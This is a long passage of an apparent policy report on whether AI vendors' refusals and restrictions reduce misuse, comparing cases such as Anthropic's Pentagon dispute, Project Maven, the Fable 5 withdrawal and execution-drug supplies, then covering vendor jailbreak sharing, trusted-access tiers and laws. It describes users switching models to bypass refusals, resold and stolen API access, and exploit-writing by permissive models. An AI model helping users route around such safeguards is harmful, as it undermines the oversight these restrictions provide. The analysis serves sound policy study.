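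The refusal had a clearer effect on what the public knows. Before 2026, the limits on Claude's military use were in private agreements that few people had heard of. The dispute led to the release of emails, accounts of meetings and a detailed description of Claude Gov's safeguards. OpenAI published parts of its contract while defending it. People can now argue about specific terms, although they still can't see how the military uses the models.

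Public pressure also changed the terms of the Pentagon's deal with OpenAI, Anthropic's replacement. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman admitted that the deal was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Three days after announcing it, OpenAI added the clause on domestic surveillance and said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, wouldn't use the service without a new agreement. Tillipman attributes these changes to the backlash. The backlash would probably have been much smaller if Anthropic had quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms, so its refusal seems to have had the kind of side effect that Glover expected from a prominent person's refusal.

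The change was modest. The surveillance clause still contains both qualifications that could weaken it. The limit on intelligence agencies is probably more useful, because it is easier to check which agency is using a model than what its staff intend. But that limit covers only OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI in talks with Pentagon after Anthropic blowup* (2026) reports that Altman asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. It isn't publicly known whether the seven companies that reached agreements in May received them.

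Those seven agreements, the full OpenAI contract and the records of classified use remain secret. The most informative record would be a log of the requests that OpenAI's filters have blocked. Investigators for Congress or the Pentagon's inspector general could count the blocked requests and check whether the same user soon sent the same task to another vendor's model. The Pentagon spent months replacing Claude, but an official with several approved models on one system could get round a refusal in seconds by switching to another model.

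## What happened when other suppliers refused or withdrew

The Pentagon replaced Claude within eight months, but it is one customer with unusual resources. Other suppliers have also refused to support a particular use or withdrawn a product that customers wanted. These cases are natural experiments, which researchers didn't arrange but can use to compare what people did before and after.

### Google and Project Maven

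In September 2017, Google signed an 18-month contract that let the Pentagon use its AI tools to analyse drone footage for Project Maven. Thousands of employees petitioned against the work. In June 2018, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would let the contract lapse the following March, according to Fortune (2018). Google's executives had described Maven as a $9 million project, but the company was giving up work it had expected to grow to $250 million a year, according to The Intercept (2018).

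The Pentagon had many other suppliers to approach, since more than 100 companies had attended a Maven industry event in October 2017 (Fortune, 2018). Microsoft took up related work in 2019 for about $30 million, and Amazon did so in 2020 for about $20 million, according to Data Center Dynamics. AI News (2019) cites a Business Insider report that Palantir had also taken on work. Google's nine months' notice gave the Pentagon time to arrange replacements, and it isn't clear that the analysis of footage ever stopped.

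The refusal still worried the Pentagon. The Center for Public Integrity, drawing on internal documents and interviews, describes officials struggling to work out how to win over Silicon Valley. But Maven grew into the targeting platform that the military had to rebuild when it dropped Claude.

Google also reversed its position, and by May 2026 it had agreed to let the military use its models on classified systems for "any lawful purpose". Fortune (2026) points out that Google can now argue it is hardly alone, because OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have accepted similar terms. Other companies' willingness to supply the military, which limited the effect of Google's refusal in 2018, had by 2026 become an argument for not refusing.

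### Police facial recognition

Three large companies stepped back from police facial recognition within four days in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its Rekognition software, which it later extended indefinitely. Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to American police departments until Congress passed a law governing it.

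Most police forces that used facial recognition bought it from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, which carried on selling after IBM, Amazon and Microsoft withdrew. Microsoft said it wasn't selling the technology to American police at the time, and IBM was a minor supplier. But Amazon had police customers, and the best known, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, stopped using Amazon's Rekognition software.

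Clearview said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had used its software by early 2020, and about 3,100 by 2021. These counts may include agencies that only tried the product, and the increase may not have come from the three refusals, since Clearview was already growing quickly. There is no national count of police searches from before and after June 2020, so nobody can say precisely how much use changed, but a sharp fall is unlikely because the main suppliers stayed in the market.

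The lesson for AI is to check whose models people use for a given purpose. If scammers mostly run open-weight models, a joint refusal by the three best-known vendors could attract a lot of attention but affect few scams.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud for a surveillance system covering Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review nine days later. On 25 September, its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

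The Israeli military unit had probably moved its data by the time Microsoft cut off its access. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* reports that up to 8,000 terabytes were held in the Netherlands. According to the Guardian's sources, cited by GeekWire, the unit moved the data out of the country within days of the Guardian's article and planned to transfer it to Amazon Web Services. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the Guardian, so the destination remains unconfirmed.

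The unit therefore seems to have started moving off Microsoft's services about seven weeks before the company cut it off. The news report, and perhaps the expectation of a refusal, prompted the move. A senior defence source told The Jerusalem Post that losing the services did not harm military operations. The early move makes this plausible, though an official would have reason to say it even if it were untrue.

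SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the extent of the disruption is unclear. It also quotes a campaign group's complaint that Microsoft had disabled only a few services for one unit and left most of its contract with the Israeli military intact. The surveillance may have been interrupted while the unit rebuilt its tools, but there is no public evidence that it shrank.

A customer with a few weeks' warning can prepare a replacement for a hosted AI model, just as it can for the service Unit 8200 used. But Unit 8200 owned its recordings and could take them along, while a customer of a hosted AI model can keep its prompts, data and software but not the model.

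### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it withdrew both models from every customer, three days after releasing them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says its other models stayed available. Fable became available again on 1 July. Mythos had been released only to a small group of security partners, so the usage figures are for Fable.

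Users could turn to other models from the first day for the behaviour that had alarmed the government. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports tests of the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the exploit code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. These results call for some caution because Anthropic wanted its models back on sale, but others could easily repeat the tests.

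#### Where Fable's users went

Many of Fable's users moved to Opus 4.8, according to *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), a study of developers who use Claude Code. It compares how often projects accepted code changes from developers who lost Fable and from a control group. The study found no clear effect from losing and regaining the best model, or from ordinary model upgrades. Its estimates for upgrades were slightly negative, with ranges that included zero.

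The comparison has limits. Fable had been out for only three days before the withdrawal, so developers had barely learned to use it. Those who switched models may also have faced different speeds and usage limits. The study covered only Claude Code, so it leaves out work that developers took to another company's tools.

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one interface, to track how many tokens users sent to each of several vendors' models. The table's token figures for the first and third weeks are calculated from the paper's totals and percentages.

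| Week in June 2026 | Main event | Anthropic's share | Tokens sent to Anthropic's models | GLM's reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | None | 19.1% | About 4.6 trillion | 0% |
| 9–15 | Fable released, then withdrawn | 20.7% | 5.95 trillion | 0% |
| 16–22 | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 | 17.7% | About 5.7 trillion | 4.7% |
| 23–29 | None | 17.6% | 5.63 trillion | 6.7% |

According to the analysis, GLM took the share Anthropic lost. But Anthropic's traffic in the last week was more than a fifth higher than before Fable came out. The zeros for GLM are also misleading, because they seem to leave out the older GLM-5.1, which handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June.

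Traffic to the older model, GLM-5.1, is a better test of whether the withdrawal drove people to GLM. It fell to between 36 billion and 50 billion tokens a day over the next three days, two of them a weekend, and jumped only on 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2. If the withdrawal had driven people to GLM, GLM-5.1 should have gained users at once. The new model's quality and price therefore probably explain more of GLM's growth than Fable's absence does.

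Both the restrictions and its lower price may have contributed to demand for GLM-5.2. Chen and Soni, reporting for Reuters, cite experts who thought the curbs on Anthropic and the delayed release of GPT-5.6 had increased demand. The Stack quotes an employee of the cloud company Databricks who called demand there "astonishing". But GLM-5.2 also cost about a sixth as much as closed American models. One analyst told Reuters to expect "partial routing, not overnight replacement", and another source said companies usually need several months to move their AI systems. The 19-day withdrawal was too short to show what those companies would have done.

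Opus 4.8 was a closer substitute for Fable than GLM-5.2 was, and Fable users could switch to it without leaving Anthropic. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* describes a test of producing business documents in which Fable scored 1,587, Opus 4.8 scored 1,356 and GLM-5.2 scored 1,266. These are Elo scores, which are calculated from head-to-head comparisons. Under the usual Elo formula, Opus 4.8 would beat Fable about 21% of the time and GLM-5.2 would beat it about 14% of the time.

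#### What businesses paid for

Most businesses seem to have stayed with Anthropic. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), based on payments by American companies, shows that the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose 1.4 percentage points in June to 42.4%, while OpenAI's share was almost level at 39.5%. But a business that moved half of its work to another vendor would still count as an Anthropic customer.

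Revenue would show such partial moves. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the withdrawal, and then recovered. Its annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. So the withdrawal cost Anthropic some sales, but the loss was small compared with its growth.

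Customers were slow to return to Fable. In the month after its return, it accounted for 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Its high price is one explanation. The model also came back with a stricter classifier that blocked more harmless coding requests and passed them to Opus 4.8. Ramp's chief economist told Hammond that new data retention rules had also put customers off.

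Some customers may have stopped trusting that Fable would remain available. In July, the developer Simon Willison (2026) thought OpenAI was winning users purely because of uncertainty over access to Fable. By late August, analysts and investors were telling Hammond that price and performance mattered more.

This fits the cases of the avian influenza researcher and Z.ai, who both turned to Anthropic's less protected models. When a vendor restricts one model and keeps selling others, its own products may be the easiest substitutes. The withdrawal is much weaker evidence about users whom a vendor refuses altogether.

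### How readily customers change models

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud to study how customers choose between models when no supplier is refusing them, and finds rapid turnover. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its traffic that month. The same ten had handled only about 30% in September, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point during the year.

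Much of this movement was between models from the same vendor. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Other releases had different effects. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, seems to have attracted new work instead of taking it from existing models. Fradkin (2025) had earlier reported that effects varied in this way. These findings come from comparing usage before and after each release, so other events in the same weeks could have affected them.

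More than half of firms on Azure used only one model in a given month, and most of the others relied on one for over 90% of their usage. These figures overstate firms' reliance on a single model, because Azure didn't offer Claude during the study and the data couldn't include models that customers bought elsewhere.

Heavy users are better prepared to switch. Ramp found that 5.8% of businesses that spend money on AI used platforms offering many models, including open-weight ones. Of these, 93.2% also paid Anthropic and 85.8% also paid OpenAI. These businesses spent a median of $248 per employee in June, compared with $10.59 for all businesses that bought AI. If one vendor refuses a request, such a company may be able to switch by changing a setting. OpenRouter lets developers name a fallback model in advance, much as the life-sciences platform did for the prompts Claude refused.

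#### From closed to open models

Customers switch between closed and open-weight models less readily than one would expect from the prices. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores. Yet open models' share of OpenRouter's traffic rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell to 25% by December. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled about 80% of tokens despite costing six times as much as open ones.

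Lisk (2026) estimated how interchangeably customers treat closed and open models, and found that competition on OpenRouter is meaningfully segmented between the two. A customer who leaves one closed model therefore tends to choose another closed model instead of an open one.

This is encouraging for vendors that restrict their models, because it suggests many customers see open models as inferior. Demirer and colleagues suggest benchmarks may miss real differences in ability, or that buyers worry about privacy, reputation and support. But these customers were mostly legitimate and could choose freely. A criminal whom every closed vendor refuses can't switch to another closed model, and probably cares little about customer support.

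OpenRouter's users are also unusual. They tend to be young technology companies that chose a service designed to make switching easy, and the site handles just under 1% of the market, according to Nagle and Yue. A hospital or bank would probably switch more slowly. Most importantly, these studies measure how attractive a rival has to be before a customer leaves, whereas a refused customer has already lost the first option and has to decide whether any other is worth switching to.

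### Execution drugs

American states that carry out the death penalty have spent more than fifteen years looking for drugs that manufacturers don't want used in executions. Until 2010, most used sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic with a single American maker, Hospira. Supplies ran short that year. In January 2011, Hospira stopped making the drug because it had planned to manufacture it in Italy, where the authorities wanted a guarantee that none would reach executioners.

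| First used | Substitute | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Thiopental from a small British wholesaler | Britain restricted exports, and American courts later blocked imports |
| December 2010 | Pentobarbital, another sedative | Its maker, Lundbeck, stopped distributors from supplying prisons in July 2011 |
| 2012 | Pentobarbital mixed to order by small pharmacies | Some pharmacies withdrew after publicity |
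| 2013 | Midazolam, a weaker sedative | Several executions went badly, and manufacturers objected |
| 2024 | Nitrogen gas, first in Alabama | Witnesses described prisoners shaking and gasping |

States found the first substitutes within months, but each lasted a shorter time or worked less well than they had hoped. In 2014, Clayton Lockett took 43 minutes to die in Oklahoma and Joseph Wood took nearly two hours in Arizona, both in executions that used midazolam. In May 2016, Pfizer also barred the use of its products in executions, which closed the last source of approved drugs still open to states. Many states responded with laws that hide their suppliers' names.

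Executions in the United States fell from 52 in 2009 to 20 in 2016, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. Drug makers' refusal to supply drugs for executions may not explain the decline. Texas found pharmacies willing to supply it and kept executing people throughout, yet its total fell from 24 to 7, a larger proportional drop than in the rest of the country. Juries had also been imposing fewer death sentences since the 1990s, and courts had halted many executions.

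The effect is clearer in individual states. South Carolina couldn't obtain drugs and executed nobody between May 2011 and September 2024. It resumed executions after a 2023 secrecy law helped it buy pentobarbital, and in 2025 it also used a firing squad. Ohio has executed nobody since July 2018. Its governor said manufacturers might stop selling medicines to the state if it used their products in executions.

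Executions nationwide fell to a low of 11 in 2021, when the pandemic was still causing delays, then rose to 25 in 2024 and 47 in 2025, the most since 2009. Florida, which had kept its own supply, carried out 19 of the 2025 executions. Suppliers' refusals delayed executions for more than a decade in some places and hardly at all in others. Political will explains much of the difference, because governors who wanted executions could pursue new suppliers, secrecy laws and new methods.

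These refusals also led some states to switch to drugs that were worse at preventing pain, and prisoners suffered in ways that execution counts don't measure. A restriction on AI could cause similar harm if it pushed users to a less reliable model for work where errors hurt other people, such as choosing military targets.

### When police protect one place

Criminologists have asked for decades whether preventing crime in one place just moves it elsewhere, which they call displacement. If a city puts cameras in a car park, thieves may steal cars two streets away instead. Crime can also move to another time, target or method, or other offenders can replace those who stop. But prevention can also reduce crime nearby, because offenders who don't know how far the protection reaches may avoid the surrounding streets. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits.

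*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), by Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or riskier in particular situations, such as better locks, lighting and cameras. The evaluations contained 574 observations, each a chance to check for one kind of displacement or diffusion. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%.

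The 26% is easy to misread. It is the share of checks that found some displacement, not the share of crime that moved, so it can't stand in for *d*, the share of blocked attempts that reappears through substitutes. For 13 of the studies, Guerette and Bowers could measure something closer to *d*, called the weighted displacement quotient. If *A* is crime in the protected area, *B* is crime in the area around it and *C* is crime in a comparison area, with 0 for before and 1 for after, then

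*WDQ* = (*B*₁/*C*₁ − *B*₀/*C*₀) / (*A*₁/*C*₁ − *A*₀/*C*₀)

If burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the protected area, rise from 100 to 110 around it, and stay at 100 in the comparison area, the quotient is 0.1 divided by −0.4, or −0.25, so a quarter of the reduction moved to the surrounding area. A positive quotient would mean the surrounding area benefited too. Where crime moved in these studies, the increase nearby tended to be smaller than the reduction in the protected area.

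Later reviews mostly agree. Bowers and colleagues (2011) examined 44 evaluations of policing focused on small areas and combined the results of 16 of them. Crime fell in the targeted places and tended to fall nearby too, though the nearby change wasn't statistically significant. Braga and colleagues (2019) reviewed 65 studies of policing at crime hot spots and also found that the benefits were more likely than crime to spread to surrounding areas.

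In Bogotá, Blattman and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,919 street segments to receive extra police patrols, better city services, both or neither. Crime fell only modestly on the treated streets, and property crime seemed to move nearby. The results ruled out a fall in total crime of more than 2–3%, though there were signs that murders and rapes fell by about 5% across the city. The researchers suggest that people who commit crimes for gain may be more willing to relocate than people who act on impulse.

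That distinction probably applies to AI better than the averages do. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with harassment in a moment of anger may not try a second one, while a fraud business will. Displacement should be more common among AI users than among burglars, because a burglar who moves has to learn new streets and risk being noticed there, whereas an AI user can switch vendors without going anywhere. Researchers would also find it harder to detect, because there are no neighbouring streets to check.

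### Why the results differ

The table compares the cases on the main conditions that affect switching. The judgements about quality and determination are rough because few of the underlying studies measured either.

| Case | Other suppliers or targets | Quality of the substitute | Cost of moving | User's determination | Effect on the use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven | Many | Good enough for the programme to expand | High, but with nine months' notice | High | It grew |
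| Police facial recognition | Several established specialists | Similar or better | Low, since most police already used them | Fairly high | No clear fall |
| Unit 8200 | A few large cloud companies | Probably similar | Low enough to move data within days | High | No known fall |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic's other models and its rivals' | Weaker, but adequate for much coding | Very low | Mixed | No clear fall |
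| Execution drugs | Few, and under public pressure | Often worse | Months to more than a decade | High in some states | It fell, then recovered |
| Protected places | Nearby targets | Less familiar | Some effort and risk | Often low | It usually fell |

The supply of adequate substitutes seems to matter more than how determined the customer is. The restricted use continued wherever several capable suppliers were willing to step in, and it fell for longest where nearly all refused. South Carolina wanted to carry out executions but couldn't for 13 years, while many of Fable's users switched easily without much determination. But these are six dissimilar cases, and people remember refusals that caused a public argument. This list would leave out a small supplier that quietly turned away a customer who then gave up.

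The execution drugs are the most hopeful case for anyone who wants AI restrictions to work, but unlike AI models, the drugs run out. Every execution uses up a dose, and stored drugs expire, so a state has to keep finding willing sellers. Copying a model's files costs almost nothing, and someone who has downloaded GLM-5.2 can keep using it whatever Z.ai decides later. One developer's release can also supply every user other vendors have refused at once, which no pharmacy could do.

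The comparison partly holds for the largest open-weight models, because a company that rents out the hardware to run them could refuse a customer just as a pharmacy can. It holds better for hosted models, because the user needs the vendor for every answer. Even so, one vendor's refusal would do little while others sell something similar. Hospira's exit delayed the states by only months, and they faced a lasting shortage only after the other manufacturers also refused.

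## Restrictions shared between vendors or required by law

AI vendors can't easily join in refusing a customer, as drug makers did when they made execution drugs scarce, because such an agreement between rivals may break competition law. But they can warn each other about people they have caught misusing their models, and they can check who users are before offering them the strongest abilities. Governments can impose a rule on every vendor, or on the user directly.

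### What vendors tell each other

The main channel between vendors is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, the members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that they spent about a year working out with their experts and lawyers what they could exchange.

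The agreement covers attempts to break into or manipulate models, abilities that could cause large-scale harm, and weaknesses such as jailbreaks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and used the shared information to develop guidance on dangerous biology and cyber requests. The update doesn't report how many warnings members exchanged or how many attacks the warnings prevented.

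When a vendor shares a jailbreak with other vendors, they can all block it. Sharing has no effect on a model that would have answered the request without a jailbreak. The Forum also concentrates on weapons of mass destruction and advanced hacking, so it may be of little use against scams and political propaganda. Companies can contact each other directly about those.

#### The Kenyan campaign

OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat misuse on its platform, which led Anthropic to investigate a suspected propaganda campaign in Kenya. Anthropic found one person using Claude to produce batches of exactly 50 posts that looked like spontaneous public opinion. Some praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking up before the 2027 election. The person also used this method to advertise shops.

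Anthropic removed the account and the organisation behind it, and set up detection for the same behaviour. The tip therefore led a second vendor to shut out someone the first had already caught. Anthropic doesn't say when the person began using either company's models, so it isn't clear whether they turned to Claude because OpenAI had acted against them.

The person running the campaign could also have easily replaced Claude, which mostly turned the topics and talking points they supplied into natural-sounding posts. Many open-weight models can do that. Anthropic found no sign that the posts had influenced real people. The case shows that a tip can work, but not that sharing it prevented much harm.

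Sharing warnings about banned users should help most when a user depends on hosted models and moves from one to the next. Suppose each of five vendors takes 30 days to detect and ban a user, who then moves to the next vendor. Without sharing, the user gets 150 days of service. If the first vendor's warning cuts detection time to three days at the other four, the total falls to 42 days. The warnings make little difference once the user can download a good enough model.

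#### Legal and practical limits

Under American antitrust law, an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer can be an illegal boycott. Sharing technical warnings carries less legal risk. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A vendor that receives a warning can also reduce the risk by investigating and deciding for itself, as Anthropic did in the Kenyan case.

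Sharing users' conversations also raises a privacy problem, because they may contain personal information about innocent people, and European law requires a legal basis for passing it on. Vendors therefore have a reason to share email addresses, IP addresses and behavioural patterns instead, although a banned user can change these more easily.

The life-sciences platform returned within days even though Anthropic had warned the other affected companies, so a warning may achieve little. The Forum plans to try sharing warnings with companies outside its membership, which could help if those companies are willing to act on them.

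### Trusted access

Trusted access makes a restriction less of a burden on legitimate users, who then have less reason to switch vendors. It also lets a vendor keep stricter safeguards for everyone else. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, while OpenAI offered its cyber tools more widely through several levels of verification, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

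Anthropic has since widened its own scheme. It extended access to about 150 more organisations in June, and in October it replaced a single level of access to its other models with three tiers, all of which include Mythos. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
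| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual applicant needs a government photo ID, a description of their security work and possibly a live selfie. A testing company that wants Red Team Access needs stronger evidence, such as professional accreditation or recent credit for finding a published flaw. Smaller firms without these can submit other proof, including proof that they have a company registration at least a year old and two certified testers. The US government helps Anthropic review every application for Specialized Access.

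Every tier still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Anthropic also warns that its filters may continue to block permitted work.

#### Who the user is and what they own

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for code that exploits a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. By default, GPT-5.5 refuses and suggests safer ways to check for the flaw. For users with trusted access, it writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on.

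The user then asks to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access refuses. GPT-5.5-Cyber, available to a smaller group, builds a tool for attacking live targets and tries it on the local test server. OpenAI says this more permissive model isn't meant to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5, so in this example the models differ mainly in what they allow the user to do.

An identity check can't establish who owns the website. The example prompt gives only an address, so the model would need information from outside the conversation to know that the test is authorised. OpenAI says it combines verification with monitoring and limits on approved uses. Anthropic requires organisations with Red Team Access to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test. Both schemes depend partly on users telling the truth.

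#### Making access harder to resell

Verification does little good if an approved customer can pass its access to strangers, and resellers have already got around Anthropic's ordinary account checks. Anthropic's cyber scheme therefore bars customers from offering a product that lets other people prompt the model freely. If an organisation in one of the higher tiers exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access.

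Defense Access currently accepts only API keys that expire within seven days, and Anthropic will stop accepting them on 15 December. The higher tiers already require organisations to turn off API keys. Associates of ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks, so even the seven-day limit would have cut that attack short. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI has taken a similar step for individuals, who since September have needed a physical security device as well as an ID check.

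Anthropic normally keeps data from everyone in its cyber scheme to look for misuse, but organisations that already have an exemption can avoid this for internal work. The life-sciences platform used a similar arrangement to hide its researchers' conversations. If nobody kept the data, an organisation that passed the identity check and then misused its access would be harder to catch.

#### The cost of waiting

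Even a two-day decision would have been too slow for Hugging Face, whose staff used an open-weight model to analyse the attack on their systems within hours. Defenders therefore need to apply for access before an emergency. Larger security companies will probably do this, but a hospital or charity may not realise it needs access until an attacker has broken in.

Outsiders also need better evidence of how well the schemes work. Vendors could publish how many legitimate applicants they reject, how long approvals take and how many verified users they later ban. A low number of bans would be reassuring only if the vendor could see what those users were doing.

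#### Why biology needs more than a classifier

Anthropic wants trusted access in biology because classifiers can't reliably identify a user's intent, as its misuse cases showed. Openly malicious requests are easier to block, but a skilled attacker has good reason to hide their intent.

Users who answer honestly about their intent may still be contributing to a weapons programme. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A classifier that correctly judged those scientists' intentions would have allowed their requests and so helped the programme.

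Verification could help with the more ordinary problem of mistaken blocks. Suppose 100,000 people each make one biology request, and 100 of them intend harm. A classifier that blocks 95% of harmful requests and 5% of legitimate ones would stop 95 harmful requests, let 5 through and block 4,995 legitimate ones.

If the vendor verifies 90% of the legitimate users and exempts them from the classifier, wrongful blocks fall to about 500. If one harmful user also passes verification, about 6 harmful requests get through instead of 5. If ten pass, about 14 or 15 get through. Trusted access can greatly reduce the burden on researchers, but even a few mistaken approvals can increase the harm.

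The companies try to prevent this by checking institutions as well as people. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires the work to fit the institution's mission. The institution must also have a way to report misconduct, protections against dishonest staff and a named person responsible for oversight, and it must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours.

OpenAI has a separate life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, eligible business customers and academic labs at American universities can apply to use it. In August 2026, Anthropic was still blocking professional biology on Fable, leaving ordinary biology customers with its less capable Opus models. Verified researchers can now apply for Mythos 5.2.

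Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. This allows different restrictions for different users. On a general test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so Fable's stricter safeguards seem to have little effect on most scientific work. The effect on biologists whose work Fable blocks is much larger than the general score suggests.

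Checking a user's institution won't rule out another Biopreparat, because a state weapons laboratory can have a respectable name and sincere employees. The avian influenza researcher also worked at a credible institution. Anthropic found about 35 research projects in a 30-day check of activity linked to hostile states' institutions. Most were ordinary civilian science, so refusing every project would block useful work, but a few deserve closer attention and approving them all would miss those.

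Trusted access therefore gives a vendor more evidence about its users but can't guarantee that their work is safe. Records of what verified users do would add to that evidence.

### Laws that bind vendors

A law can make several vendors adopt a safeguard even if they don't trust each other. How this affects switching between vendors depends on what the law requires.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report major incidents. A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

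The Act also applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, and open-weight developers must meet its duties for high-risk models. It could therefore reduce the number of poorly protected models available in Europe. But vendors can still set different usage policies, so one can refuse a lawful surveillance project that another accepts.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. They can face penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow their own published plans. However, the law doesn't set a minimum standard for refusing requests, and a developer can change its plan if it publishes the new version and explains why.

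#### Washington's new gate

In June 2026, the Trump administration signed what CyberScoop calls a scaled-back executive order on AI security. The order calls for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. It says it doesn't create a licensing requirement.

The government's other actions that month make the word "voluntary" less convincing. It used export controls to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to withdraw both. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis from October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

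According to Anthropic's product page, Mythos 5 returned first to a set of American organisations that the government had approved. The government was then deciding who could use a particular model. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials wouldn't disclose how the AI testing framework worked. Without that information, it is hard to know whether every developer faces the same standard.

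A common standard could prevent users from avoiding one vendor's safeguards by switching to another. An order aimed at one company leaves its competitors' models available, and in Fable's case it also left Anthropic's older models available. The June order was therefore legally binding but had many of the same weaknesses as a single company's refusal.

#### A rule against refusing

A rule shared across vendors can also remove restrictions. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which manages purchasing for federal agencies, proposed a clause for civilian AI contracts. The draft, as quoted by Tillipman, would bar a system from refusing to produce outputs or conduct analyses "based on the Contractor’s or Service Provider’s discretionary policies".

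This would extend the approach of Hegseth's January memo beyond the military. Under today's terms, an agency that one vendor refuses may have to find another. Under the draft clause, every vendor that wanted the agency's business would have to give up that kind of refusal. In the earlier arithmetic, ten vendors that each refused 80% of the time had an 11% chance of all refusing. If all ten accepted the clause, their chance of refusing because of company policy would be close to zero.

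There are reasonable arguments for such a clause. A tax office shouldn't find out during an audit that its supplier objects to a lawful calculation, and taxpayers shouldn't pay twice because one model won't do routine work. But the wording could cover filters that stop an official from building profiles of people who have broken no law. A narrower clause could guarantee specified services and leave vendors free to refuse others.

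The word "discretionary" may not cover refusals that the law requires. If Congress prohibited a particular kind of surveillance, a vendor that blocked it could argue that it was following the law and not its own policy. Legislation could then protect a restriction that the vendor couldn't protect by contract.

### Laws that bind users

A law that restricts an activity applies whichever AI model someone uses for it. An agency that needs a warrant for a search still needs one if it switches from Claude to Grok or runs an open-weight model. Developing a biological weapon is a crime even if no AI company has a rule against it.

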